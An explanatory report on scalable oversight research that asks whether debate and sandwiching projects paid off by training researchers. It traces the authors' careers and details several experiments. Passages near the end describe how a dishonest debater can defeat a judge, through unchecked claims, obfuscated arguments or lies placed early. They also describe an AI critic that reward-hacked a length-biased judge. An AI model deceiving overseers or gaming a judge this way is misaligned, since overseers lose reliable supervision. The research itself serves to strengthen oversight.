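# Researcher training as a return on scalable oversight research

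## What does it mean to defend scalable oversight research by the people it trained?

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways people can supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot fully judge themselves. Critics complain that the companies building the most capable AI systems have used little of this research. One answer is that the research was worthwhile because it trained the people who did it, some of whom later brought their skills to the teams that work on the safety of those systems.

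### A judge who does not know physics

A company might pay a history graduate to grade an AI system's answers to doctoral-level physics questions. For each question, the system picks one of four options and supports it with a page of fluent derivation that she cannot follow. GPQA, a benchmark of 448 such questions in biology, physics and chemistry, gives an idea of how hard the questions would be for her. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they had free use of the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. People who held or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65%.

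Her grades matter because developers train models on grades like hers. Usually, people choose the better of two answers, and training makes the model produce more of the kind they prefer. If she keeps preferring the derivation that sounds right, the model learns to produce derivations that sound right. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal as supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance, when even the physicist is in the historian's position. That has already happened in Go. Google DeepMind (2025), which calls the same problem "amplified oversight", cites a move by its program AlphaGo whose quality expert players did not recognise when they saw it.

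An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure that sets who answers, who criticises, who judges and what each is rewarded for. Letting the historian chat with the system and press it for inconsistencies is about the simplest protocol possible. A more elaborate one gives her a second model to find errors in the first model's derivation.

Debate is the best-known protocol. Two AI systems, or two people, argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a zero-sum game in which both debaters see the question, state their answers and take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which the judge picks a winner. The scheme assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. One example in the paper shows why a weak judge might be enough. Two debaters disagree about how many prime numbers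 lie below some number, and there are far too many for the judge to count. A debater who gives a false total must also give a false count for at least one half of the range, so the opponent points to that half. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues say that whether people can judge messier arguments this way is an empirical question.

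A sandwiching experiment tests a protocol for getting reliable answers out of a model. The experimenter chooses a task on which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants use the protocol without help from the experts, who only check the result at the end. In the physics case, historians would work with the model and physicists would grade the answers. Bowman and colleagues took the design from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra and ran a small, simplified version of it, using existing answer keys in place of the experts. Their participants, who only chatted with an unreliable assistant, scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

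### The charge, and what developers actually use

Expectations of this research were high. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the broad family of methods that includes scalable oversight as the developers' "current best guess plan" for aligning stronger systems. The charge of waste is that researchers spent years designing and testing protocols, but the developers did not train their models with them, so the money and effort went into papers that changed nothing about how anyone builds or checks an AI system.

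*Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* makes an almost opposite complaint, arguing that the work looks mostly like capabilities research, meaning research that makes AI systems more capable. A commenter there adds that developers will pursue it for profit as soon as it becomes tractable. Developers can hardly ignore a piece of research that they would have done anyway, although each complaint could be right about a different protocol. Judging how far the charge of waste holds requires looking at what developers report.

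At Google DeepMind, most of the amplified oversight team's effort goes into experiments on debate, which Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that the team has not yet published. They describe two other kinds of work as reaching production: probes, which read a model's internal activity and help to block misuse, and monitoring systems for the AI agents that the company runs internally. At OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that an AI critic reviews every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) inside the company, that by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, and that authors change their code after 52.7% of its comments. OpenAI also uses automated checks as a source of reward when it trains models to write code, and it tolerates more false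 alarms there. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported new evaluations and monitoring of whole sequences of actions, which the company added after a long-running model failed in unforeseen ways. In August, OpenAI described monitoring its models' written reasoning, with a focus on internal use and large training runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists training towards the values in a written constitution, crowd workers who choose between answers, and an automated audit of the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* also describes supervised training on answers that follow the constitution when users face an ethical dilemma.

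So the charge is fairly strong against debate. Shah and Farquhar mention no Google model that learned from debates. A researcher with few resources can prompt two copies of a finished model to debate each other, but this only approximates the protocol. Bowman and colleagues point out that the full version needs a training objective that sets the two sides against each other.

It is weaker against critique. OpenAI's reviewer follows earlier work on CriticGPT, a model that the company's scalable oversight team trained in 2024 to find bugs in code. Trębacz and colleagues say that this research "shaped our methods" but was unsuitable for deployment. In a talk under the same title, Trębacz presented the reviewer as "scalable oversight in practice". These are the developer's own accounts, and they don't establish how much the earlier work contributed to the reviewer. A sceptic can add that code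 review is a milder problem than the historian's, because OpenAI's engineers can understand code but have too much of it to read, while the historian couldn't follow the physics even with all year to try.

### The reply

In its strongest form, the talent reply holds even if the charge is true. If no developer ever trains a model by debate and nobody reads the papers on it, researchers will still have had to run the experiments. To run a sandwiching study, a researcher has to find a task that the model half knows, keep the experts' knowledge away from the participants, decide in advance what would count as success, and notice when a model is persuading people of something false. A frontier safety team (which works on the safety of a developer's most capable models), a government institute or an independent evaluator needs people who can do such things, whatever methods it ends up using. Most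 bets in a young field fail, but on this view a failed bet was still worth making if it trained a capable researcher, who can go on to work on whichever method does turn out to matter.

A project from MATS is an example of what defenders have in mind. MATS is an independent programme that pairs new researchers with mentors for 12 weeks in Berkeley, and some stay on for another 6 to 12 months in London. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, two of whom were MATS fellows, wrote a benchmark for oversight protocols. They devised a score for how much a protocol favours truth-telling over deception, released software for computing it, and tested it on debate. Even if nobody else ever runs the software, two fellows have helped design and build an evaluation. Defenders count that as a return. This report calls it the talent effect, meaning the safety work that gets done because a project trained, attracted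 or vouched for researchers, in addition to the project's findings.

Nobody appears to have published a retrospective defense of oversight research in particular that rests on the people it trained. The 2021 proposal behind sandwiching did mention career benefits, but only in advance and as a secondary consideration. Bowman and colleagues expected their kind of experiment to yield experience as well as evidence, but they wanted the experience for refining the protocols, not for staffing other teams. MATS calls itself a research and educational initiative, but that description covers every subject its fellows take up, not just oversight. The retrospective argument, that the researchers trained make up for the protocols that went unused, is therefore a reconstruction. It is a fair one because it combines things that people in the field do say, but no author has yet had to defend it against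 objections or quantify it.

### Five claims inside one argument

The reply sounds like a single observation about where people went. It needs five things to be true.

1. People who worked on oversight projects moved to frontier safety teams. This is a matter of record, at least in principle, though a count should keep developers, government institutes and independent evaluators apart.
2. The project caused the move or made the person better at the work. Good programmes choose promising people, and promising people do well afterwards with or without a programme. That is a selection effect: a difference in outcomes that comes from who was chosen.
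3. The people used what they had learned. Someone who spent a year on debate and now negotiates access agreements with developers may be doing valuable safety work while using none of it.
4. The gain was larger than other work would have given. The same salaries, computing budget and mentors' hours could have gone into a different line of research, and that would have trained people too.
5. The argument was not invented afterwards. If funders and researchers gave training as a reason when they chose the work, the reply reports a plan that succeeded. If it turned up only after the protocols had disappointed, it deserves more suspicion.

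The fifth claim is a different kind of claim from the others. A defence of oversight research that comes late could still describe a real benefit. But its timing affects how much to trust the defenders' choice of evidence, because people looking for consolation tend to remember the former colleague who now runs a team and forget the one who left the field.

The size of the effect depends on the middle claims. Suppose twenty people pass through oversight projects and ten of them join safety teams. Seven of the ten would have joined anyway, so the projects account for three moves. One of the three displaced an equally good candidate, which leaves a net gain of two people. If another research programme of the same cost would also have added two, training is no reason to have preferred oversight. The seven could still have become better researchers through the projects, and that improvement should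 count, but a list of former participants and their current employers is not enough to establish it.

This defense depends on what would have happened had the project not existed. Nobody can observe that directly, and both the defender and the critic are tempted to assume whatever suits their case. The defender imagines that the participants would have taken ordinary software jobs instead of doing research, while the critic imagines them working with the same mentors on a better topic.

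### Four ways to produce a researcher

"Trained" is a loose word for what a project does to the supply of safety researchers. The project may teach skills, which is what most people mean by the word. A participant might learn, for example, to design a task that exposes a judge's errors. If the effect comes from skills, she should do better work even for an employer who has never heard of the project.

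A project may also draw people into the field. An engineer who planned to build recommendation systems might come across debate, find it interesting, join a project for three months and stay in AI safety. The field would have gained her even if the project taught her only what any good engineering job would have. The topic could matter a good deal in attracting people this way. Debate is easy to explain and has some elegant theory behind it. Irving and colleagues show that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle a far larger class of problems than the judge could solve or check alone. A result like that may attract mathematicians whom a monitoring project would not, but this is a guess about their motives, and checking it would mean asking them.

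Certification is a weaker defense of the research. A finished paper with a respected mentor's name on it helps employers tell which applicants do good research, though certification doesn't make those applicants more able. Better information has some value, because it puts better people into scarce jobs. But where the number of jobs is fixed, each person a paper helps into a job displaces someone else, and the gain is only the difference between the two. Certification also depends little on the paper's subject, so oversight research has no particular advantage over anything else a newcomer could publish.

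Finally, projects produce teams and mentors. Co-authors recommend and hire one another, and a person who has been through one project can supervise the next. Shah and Farquhar say that their team at Google DeepMind, which covers much more than oversight, has advised over 70 pieces of outside work in two years. If some of those advisers learned to supervise research while working on a debate project, part of the benefit went to people who have never worked on oversight, and searching those people's publications would not reveal it.

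## Where did the researchers who worked on oversight projects go?

Choosing the papers first and then looking up all their authors avoids picking out only the successes. The five papers followed here came out between 2018 and 2024. They have 36 different authors, three of whom (Samuel Bowman, Jan Leike and Jeff Wu) worked on two of the papers each.

### Five papers and their authors

The oldest project is the 2018 debate proposal by Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI. Apart from the theory, they ran one small experiment, with no human judge. Two agents competed to convince a simple classifier which handwritten digit an image showed, and the classifier saw only a few of the image's pixels. With six pixels, the competition raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

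Four years later, seven OpenAI researchers trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports that people who had the models' help found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The researchers also compared models' ability to tell good answers from bad ones with their ability to explain what was wrong. They found no clear trend of the second ability catching up with the first as models grew, which implies that even a large model may detect flaws that it does not describe.

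Two groups then tested debate on hard questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), by seven researchers at New York University, used people as debaters. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the difference disappeared. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find a difference with AI debaters. A model wrote up to sixteen versions of each argument, and the researchers kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after these debates and 78% after hearing a single model.

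In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) replaced the human supervisor with a weak model. They trained a strong model on the weak model's labels, which contained mistakes. Their score is the share of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels that this training closed. If the weak model gets 60% right, and the strong model gets 75% after training on the weak model's labels and 90% after training on correct ones, the score is one half. On language tasks, GPT-4 scored about one half with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged confident answers. The methods worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

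That study's twelve authors all worked at OpenAI, and they account for nearly a third of the author places. Its place on the list is debatable. Burns and colleagues aim to get good behaviour out of a model despite poor supervision, which they contrast with improving the supervision. But they add that their set-up can be used to compare oversight methods, and some of the same people did both kinds of work at OpenAI. Without their paper, the list would have 26 authors.

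### Employers before and after

The table gives the number of authors who already worked at OpenAI or Anthropic when they wrote the paper, and the latest kind of frontier safety team that each author is on record as joining. The bottom row counts each person once.

| Paper | Authors | Already at OpenAI or Anthropic | Later safety post: developer | Later safety post: government | Later safety post: evaluator | Left OpenAI, next job not traced | Later career not checked |
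|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Irving and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Saunders and colleagues | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Michael and colleagues | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Burns and colleagues | 12 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Khan and colleagues | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Different people** | **36** | **24** | **2** | **2** | **2** | **5** | **25** |

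Two thirds of the authors already worked for one of the two developers, so their later safety jobs are not evidence that an oversight project brought them into the field. An employer's name also does not always show what someone worked on. Burns and colleagues describe their paper as a project of the Superalignment Generalization team, which makes its purpose clear, but the author lists of the 2018 and 2022 papers give only "OpenAI".

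The talent reply depends much more on the other twelve people. Six were at New York University, and the other six listed University College London, the MATS training programme or the speech-technology company Speechmatics. John Hughes and Dan Valentine, who both listed MATS, are the sort of newcomers a defender of the reply has in mind. But the table includes a later job for only one of the twelve, David Rein, so the share of newcomers who reached a frontier safety team could be anything from one in twelve to all of them. Twelve out of twelve would be an extraordinary record for the projects, but even then many of these people might have got there by another route.

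The six people with a recorded safety post are also a poor sample of the 36. They include the head of Anthropic and a man who became chief scientist of a government institute, and public records are most complete for prominent people. The table has no column for people who moved into ordinary AI work or left AI altogether, because no such move turned up. That is weak evidence that nobody made one, since 25 careers remain unchecked and newspapers seldom report a researcher leaving for a job outside AI.

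### David Rein and Beth Barnes

Rein's career fits the talent reply better than any other on the list. He was an early employee at Cohere, where he helped train language models. At New York University he worked with Bowman and shared first authorship of the debate experiment with Julian Michael and Salsabila Mahdi. He also created GPQA there, a benchmark of doctoral-level science questions that is not one of the five papers. He then went to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates what frontier models can do, where he co-wrote studies of how long a task AI systems can complete and how AI tools affect software developers' productivity.

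In a podcast interview with Rein and Beth Barnes, METR's founder, the interviewer asked when they realised that existing evaluations were inadequate. Rein said he had been thinking about the problem of scalable oversight, which was a major motivation for GPQA and "what really got me started on evaluations". The quotation comes from the Transcript Desk's edited transcript, *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*.

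Rein credits the problem, though, and doesn't mention the debate experiment or anything he learned by running it. His answer is good evidence that the topic drew him towards evaluations, and weaker evidence that a project taught him to do them. He was already trying to make progress on alignment when he worked with Bowman, so the topic didn't draw him away from an unrelated career. He also built a dataset, GPQA, as well as testing a debate protocol. Someone could have become interested in hard-to-check answers, written GPQA and joined METR without ever organising a debate.

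Barnes is probably the best-known person to have gone from debate to evaluations, but she is not in the table because she wrote none of the five papers. According to METR's *Beth Barnes*, she worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting progress in deep learning, then evaluated scalable oversight techniques at OpenAI. She also "redid OpenAI's Debate framework" there, according to a METR job advertisement. In 2022 she started ARC Evals with Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate paper, and in December 2023 it became the separate organisation METR.

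Those dates show that she did the debate work before the evaluations, but not that it prepared her for them. She also helped OpenAI develop safety targets and checked code models for misalignment before release. Those checks are closer than debate to what METR went on to do. In the podcast interview, she gave a different reason from Rein's for her choice. She had realised that AI would matter a great deal, and that people could not agree on what current models could do, let alone on what would come next. According to METR's advertisement, its research lead, Daniel Ziegler, had also worked at OpenAI, on training models from human feedback and on the infrastructure for GPT-3. METR's leaders had therefore worked on several OpenAI projects, and debate was one of them.

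Using a fixed list of papers keeps a defender from hand-picking people like Barnes, but it leaves out people who did the work without being listed as authors. Michael and colleagues thank Barnes, Christiano and Geoffrey Irving in their acknowledgements. They also recruited 19 people to debate and judge, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team. If one of those undergraduates took up AI safety after a summer of debating about science fiction, that would be part of the talent effect, but a count based on the author list would miss it.

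### William Saunders and Ought

William Saunders had a longer history with oversight than most of his co-authors. He took a master's in computer science at the University of Waterloo, then worked at Google and at Ought, which researched how to break reasoning into checkable steps. He describes his later career in his Alignment Forum profile. He joined OpenAI's alignment team in 2021 and helped develop the critique method, then moved to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. There he worked on using language models to explain the features inside other models, and later managed the team of four that released the open-source transformer debugger. He resigned on 15 February 2024.

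Saunders then moved into evaluation. His staff page at ARC Evals, METR's earlier name, lists him as a member of technical staff who had most recently worked on alignment at OpenAI. By June 2026, METR's page described him as former staff and did not mention a new employer. The table still counts him under independent evaluators because he did join one, so the total in that column is higher than the number of people now working in evaluation.

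It is hard to judge how much the work on critiques influenced his move. METR's description of him mentions both scalable oversight and interpretability, but his interpretability work was more recent, and he led it. He had also come to oversight through Ought, well before the 2022 paper. If an oversight project brought him into safety research, it was probably earlier than the one on the list.

Ought is a useful test of the talent reply because it took a different path from the developers. Its central idea, factored cognition, was to split a hard question into smaller ones that a person could check, and to supervise the reasoning at each step. An AI system trained this way would learn from feedback on the steps, whereas the usual method gives feedback only on the final answer. Ought then used the idea in Elicit, an AI research assistant. In *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*, Ought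 co-founder stuhlmueller called Elicit the organization's bet on this approach and hoped that others would adopt the approach because it served their interests.

The people who stayed at Ought through that turn went on to build Elicit, a research tool they hoped would also help alignment. Whether that counts as a gain for frontier safety depends on what each person worked on, which a staff list would not settle. Saunders is the only Ought employee whose later career is traced here. Asked who was still researching factored cognition, stuhlmueller named Bowman at New York University, Alex Gray at OpenAI and Jonathan Uesato at DeepMind. This suggests that the idea had reached other organisations, but it doesn't show where the rest of Ought's staff went.

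### Geoffrey Irving and his co-authors

Irving has worked on debate longer than anyone else in the table whose career is on record. He was not a trainee when he proposed it. LawZero's short biography, *Geoffrey Irving*, lists a Stanford doctorate in computer science, work on computational physics and geometry at employers including Pixar and Weta Digital, and co-leadership of a Google Brain project on proving theorems with neural networks. He led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and later the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind.

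At DeepMind, Irving returned to two weaknesses in his original debate proposal. It let the honest debater use a number of computing steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and its method for checking long simulations worked only when nothing in them was random. Real AI systems have limited time and often behave randomly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presented protocols that handle random behaviour and require only a polynomial number of steps from the honest side, which grows far more slowly, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

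Irving moved to the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he gives two reasons. He thought safety was progressing too slowly compared with AI, so governments needed to understand the risks that remained. He also thought technical work close to policy was even more short-staffed than developers' safety teams, especially at senior levels. The institute already had staff running evaluations, but when asked what else there was for him to do, he wrote a long list on the whiteboard. He then spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, focusing on the risk of loss of control.

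Irving continued to work on debate at the institute. His forum page, *Geoffrey Irving*, lists posts from June 2025 on a new debate protocol and posts from August 2025 on the Alignment Project, the institute's research programme. In June 2026, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that researchers from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, an alignment theory group, were starting a non-profit called Sequent. Irving is one of the founders of the non-profit, which has since changed its name to Resolution. It wants to work on scalable oversight, among other areas. It plans to hire experienced researchers and, for now, doesn't intend to take on beginners who need a lot of mentoring.

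Irving's career is impressive, but it mostly doesn't support the argument that oversight projects train researchers, because he brought his experience to debate and helped create a subject in which others could train. His later positions are therefore little evidence of what an oversight project does for someone who arrives without a track record. It would be more useful to study the careers of his junior colleagues to see what he may have passed on to them.

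His two co-authors also reached influential positions. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and now leads Anthropic, where he has authority over safety work but isn't on a safety team in the usual sense. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, the "ARC" in ARC Evals. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he also served as a senior adviser to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's counterpart to the British institute. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind the company, appointed him to its board and to its safety and security committee. He attends meetings of the company's own board as a non-voting observer. The table lists him under government because a board seat isn't a research post.

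### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

The same author lists include some of OpenAI's most visible departures. Saunders left in February 2024, and Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the superalignment team together, resigned in May. Goldman (2024) reported in the Fortune article *Exodus at OpenAI* that Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeff Wu and Steven Bills had also left by late August. The 2022 critique paper and the 2023 weak-to-strong paper had 17 different authors between them, and at least seven of them left OpenAI in the first eight months of 2024.

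Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had once worked on the safety of future, more general AI systems and that about 16 were left. This is one former employee's estimate, and it covers much more than oversight. He described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, although he said he could not speak for all of them. Leike gave a similar reason for leaving, saying that safety had lost out to new products. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's record on safety.

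Of the six who left from May onwards, Leike is the only one whose next job this trace covers. He joined Anthropic later that May. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* quotes his announcement that he would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research. This is about as direct a transfer of expertise as the record contains, since he took the subjects of both his papers to a competitor. But it is a poor example of training, because he was already running OpenAI's work on those subjects.

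Goldman gives no next employer for Burns, Kirchner, Wu, Bills or Sutskever, so the table counts them only as departures. Some may have joined safety teams at other organisations, but a move from one developer to another adds nobody to the field. It helps the field if the new employer makes better use of the person, or if the old one hires and trains a replacement. OpenAI instead dissolved the superalignment team after Leike left, and according to Kokotajlo some of its remaining members moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects.

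## What does a researcher learn by running an oversight experiment?

Researchers presumably get better at the work they do on an experiment, and a published paper shows what work the experiment required. But co-authors seldom do the same work, so a list of authors doesn't show what each one had a chance to learn. Michael and colleagues ran a debate study at New York University that took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results, and their paper lists who did what. Michael led the building of the website where people debated, Rein led the development of the AI debaters, and both designed the experiment with Mahdi and Bowman. Two of the seven authors, Julien Dirani and Vishakh Padmakumar, are listed only under overall direction and under debating and judging, so they had less chance than the other five to learn how to design such a study.

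### One debate experiment, step by step

The researchers first needed questions with known answers that a judge who had not read the story could not guess. They took them from QuALITY, an existing set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. They kept questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader got right with unlimited time. They dropped any that a sentence or two of the story would settle, and they cut the four options to the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. This takes skill at telling a hard question from a bad one, and a beginner who keeps whatever readers get wrong will collect a lot of muddled questions. Even after this filtering, bad questions contributed to 13% of the wrong verdicts in debates.

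Withholding the story from the judge is easy, but its contents can still leak. Judges saw only the debaters' arguments and the short passages they quoted, which averaged 3.5% of the story. Because the stories were fiction, general knowledge was little help, and in 91% of debates the judge began within five percentage points of 50–50. The researchers also noticed that debaters who defended the wrong answer often took longer to write. A judge could have learned to use the delay as a clue, so the website held back each debater's speech until both were ready. Controlling information is a skill of its own, and a newcomer could easily miss a leak like this one because it doesn't show up in the transcript.

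The team then recruited 12 undergraduate debaters and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years, and six of its own members also took part. Recruiting skilled debaters guards against the serious mistake of testing a protocol against incompetent liars. When GPT-4 argued alone for the wrong answer, judges chose correctly 87% of the time, more often than when it argued for the right one. People who argued alone for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. A team that tested only GPT-4 might have concluded that judges need no protection. Including team members had a drawback, though, because they knew what result the team hoped to find.

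Judges earned an hourly wage whatever they decided, so the researchers used a leaderboard to give them a reason to be careful. A judge's score for one debate was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Suppose a judge is really 70% sure. If she reports 70%, she can expect to score about −0.88 before the charge for extra rounds. If she exaggerates and reports 99%, she can expect about −2.00, because the three times in ten that she is wrong now cost her a great deal. Incentive design means finding a rule like this, under which honesty pays best. A beginner might simply give a judge one point for each percentage point she places on the right answer. That sounds fair, but the same judge would then average 58 points by being honest and 70 by claiming certainty.

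The researchers also needed a stronger baseline for debate than guessing, so they compared it with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert. Consultancy represents the worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, where a model argues fluently for something false and nobody contradicts it. The consultant could write twice as much per round as each debater, so that judges got the same amount of text in both conditions. Choosing a fair comparison is probably the hardest skill on this list, and it's easy to leave too late. The researchers introduced consultancy only in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, and by then the mix of participants had changed.

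The researchers collected 413 sessions. With GPT-4 as the expert, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. With human experts, they were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. This larger gap is still statistically significant after adjusting for differences in judges' skill, but only just. If the protocols were equally accurate, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

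Because judges gave probabilities as well as verdicts, the researchers could check calibration, which is how well the judges' confidence matched their accuracy. Judges who were at least 95% sure after a human debate were right 88% of the time. Someone new to this work tends to record only the verdict, and then cannot tell a judge whom the liar has convinced from one who is still guessing. The convinced judge is the bigger problem for oversight, because people rarely recheck an answer they feel sure about.

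Finally, the researchers read every failed session and labelled what had gone wrong. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had neglected an important piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped too soon, either after one round or immediately after changing her mind. In consultancies, the most common failure, at 52%, was that the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest expert. Reading transcripts teaches a researcher to diagnose a failure and suggest a repair, such as a compulsory extra round whenever the judge changes sides. The debate percentages are imprecise because judges got only about 25 debates wrong, and 46% of those is roughly eleven.

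### Building GPQA

In the debate study, the expert's advantage was access to a short story that the judge could have read in an hour. GPQA, Rein's set of science questions, creates a knowledge gap that nobody can close that quickly.

Specialists wrote the questions. Other specialists in the same field then tried to answer them, to check that each question had an answer an expert would accept. Skilled people from other fields also tried, with unrestricted access to the web. The payment scheme rewarded writers for questions that the specialists got right and the outsiders got wrong.

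That reward needs both halves, because writers paid only for outsiders' failures would submit badly worded questions that everybody fails, and writers paid only for specialists' successes would submit easy ones. A beginner is also likely to recruit outsiders who give up after two minutes, and then to conclude that the question is hard. GPQA's outsiders spent an average of more than half an hour on each question and scored 34%. The specialists' score of 65% calls for some caution, because they disagreed with the answer key about a third of the time. Usually the specialist will have made the mistake, but where the key is wrong, a judge in an oversight experiment will be marked down for a correct answer.

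A sandwiching experiment needs these layers. An experimenter can have an outsider act as judge, let one model advise her or two models debate, and measure how far her accuracy rises from 34% towards 65%. The answer key shows whether she was right, and the web test makes it unlikely that she just looked the answer up. Enabling such experiments was a large part of Rein's purpose, although developers later used GPQA widely to test their models' capabilities.

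### Thinking like the dishonest debater

Protocol thinking means specifying what each party in a procedure is allowed to do, asking what each would gain by misleading the judge, and looking for strategies that would make the procedure fail.

A judge has six minutes to decide whether a company's accounts hide a loss. Anna, who is honest, says they do. Ben says they don't. The judge needs one minute to check any entry in the books. Ben cites ten entries and misdescribes every one. Anna could expose them all, but the judge has time to check only six, so four false claims remain unchecked. If the judge treats a claim that nobody has disproved as true, Ben wins without having to defend any of his lies, because he can make claims faster than the judge can check them.

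One fix is a rule that anyone caught in a false statement loses. Anna now picks the most obvious of the ten lies, the judge spends a minute checking it, and the debate is over. Irving and colleagues' original proposal had a rule of this kind. Ben can respond with one enormous claim, for example that the year's 400 entries add up to a profit. The judge cannot check 400 entries in six minutes, but Anna can keep halving the disputed total, as in the argument about prime numbers. Nine splits reach a single entry. At 20 seconds a split, that takes three minutes, and the judge needs another minute to check the entry.

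Ben can still wait for Anna to misread a figure and then demand the penalty against her. Michael and colleagues dropped the rule partly because honest people make such mistakes. He can also build an argument with so many connected steps that Anna knows the conclusion is false but cannot say which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano found this problem when they ran debates about physics puzzles at OpenAI, and they called it obfuscated arguments. Halving doesn't help, because it works only if the honest side knows which half is wrong.

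The time limit was a weakness in the New York study, which penalized judges 0.05 per round to keep them from reading the whole story through quotations. The researchers had calculated that a judge who was 90% confident would gain from another round even if it raised her confidence by only two percentage points. Judges stopped early anyway, perhaps because another round also took effort, which the formula left out. A dishonest debater who knew that judges stopped early would put the best lie in the opening statement.

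AI systems can find such weaknesses without anyone suggesting them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model judged whether each solution was right, and the critic's reward rose with how often the judge rejected the solution. In early runs the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. The researchers then limited critiques to 150 words and penalised any excess. With the limit, the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it trained without a critic, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The researchers acknowledge that a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake. The experiment used problems with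 known answers and an AI judge, so it doesn't show that a person would be any harder to exploit.

### What experiments with people have found since 2024

The results up to 2024 depended heavily on what the experimenters hid from the judges. In two experiments from 2022, judges could skim the story for 90 seconds, and debate did not significantly help them. When judges could not see the story at all, debate between people helped in the New York study, and debate between AI systems helped in Khan and colleagues' 2024 study. Those judges also had no opinions about the stories, unlike most people who have to judge a claim about the real world.

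In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people have strong opinions, COVID-19. They screened 650 candidates to find 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates between AI systems, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 sessions with a single AI consultant. Most of debate's advantage came from the mainstream judges. Among sceptics, the advantage was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

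The newest study is larger, but its result is weaker. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total, on little-known scientific and technological developments such as mirror life. The debaters were more capable than the judges but had no secret text. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who questioned a consultant. This supports debate, but 57.6% is not far above chance, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started lower. Combining several judges' verdicts, weighted by their confidence, reached 65.3% accuracy.

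Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions, because people who answered a related question scored about as well as people who answered the debated one. But the related-question group's score of 58.4% was not significantly above chance, and the data are compatible with a difference between the groups of more than ten points in either direction. Failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that there is none, which statistics courses teach early but researchers can easily forget when they like the result.

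Beating a consultant who is wrong half the time is also a low bar if the real model is usually right, since a judge could do well by believing everything the model says. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used that strategy as a tougher baseline. In the study, 192 people each answered four hard questions with help from a chatbot that had answered exactly three of the four correctly beforehand. The participants knew that it was right most of the time. After talking with it they got 71% right, compared with the 75% they would have got by accepting all its answers. Showing them arguments for both sides gave no overall benefit, although it helped when the chatbot was wrong.

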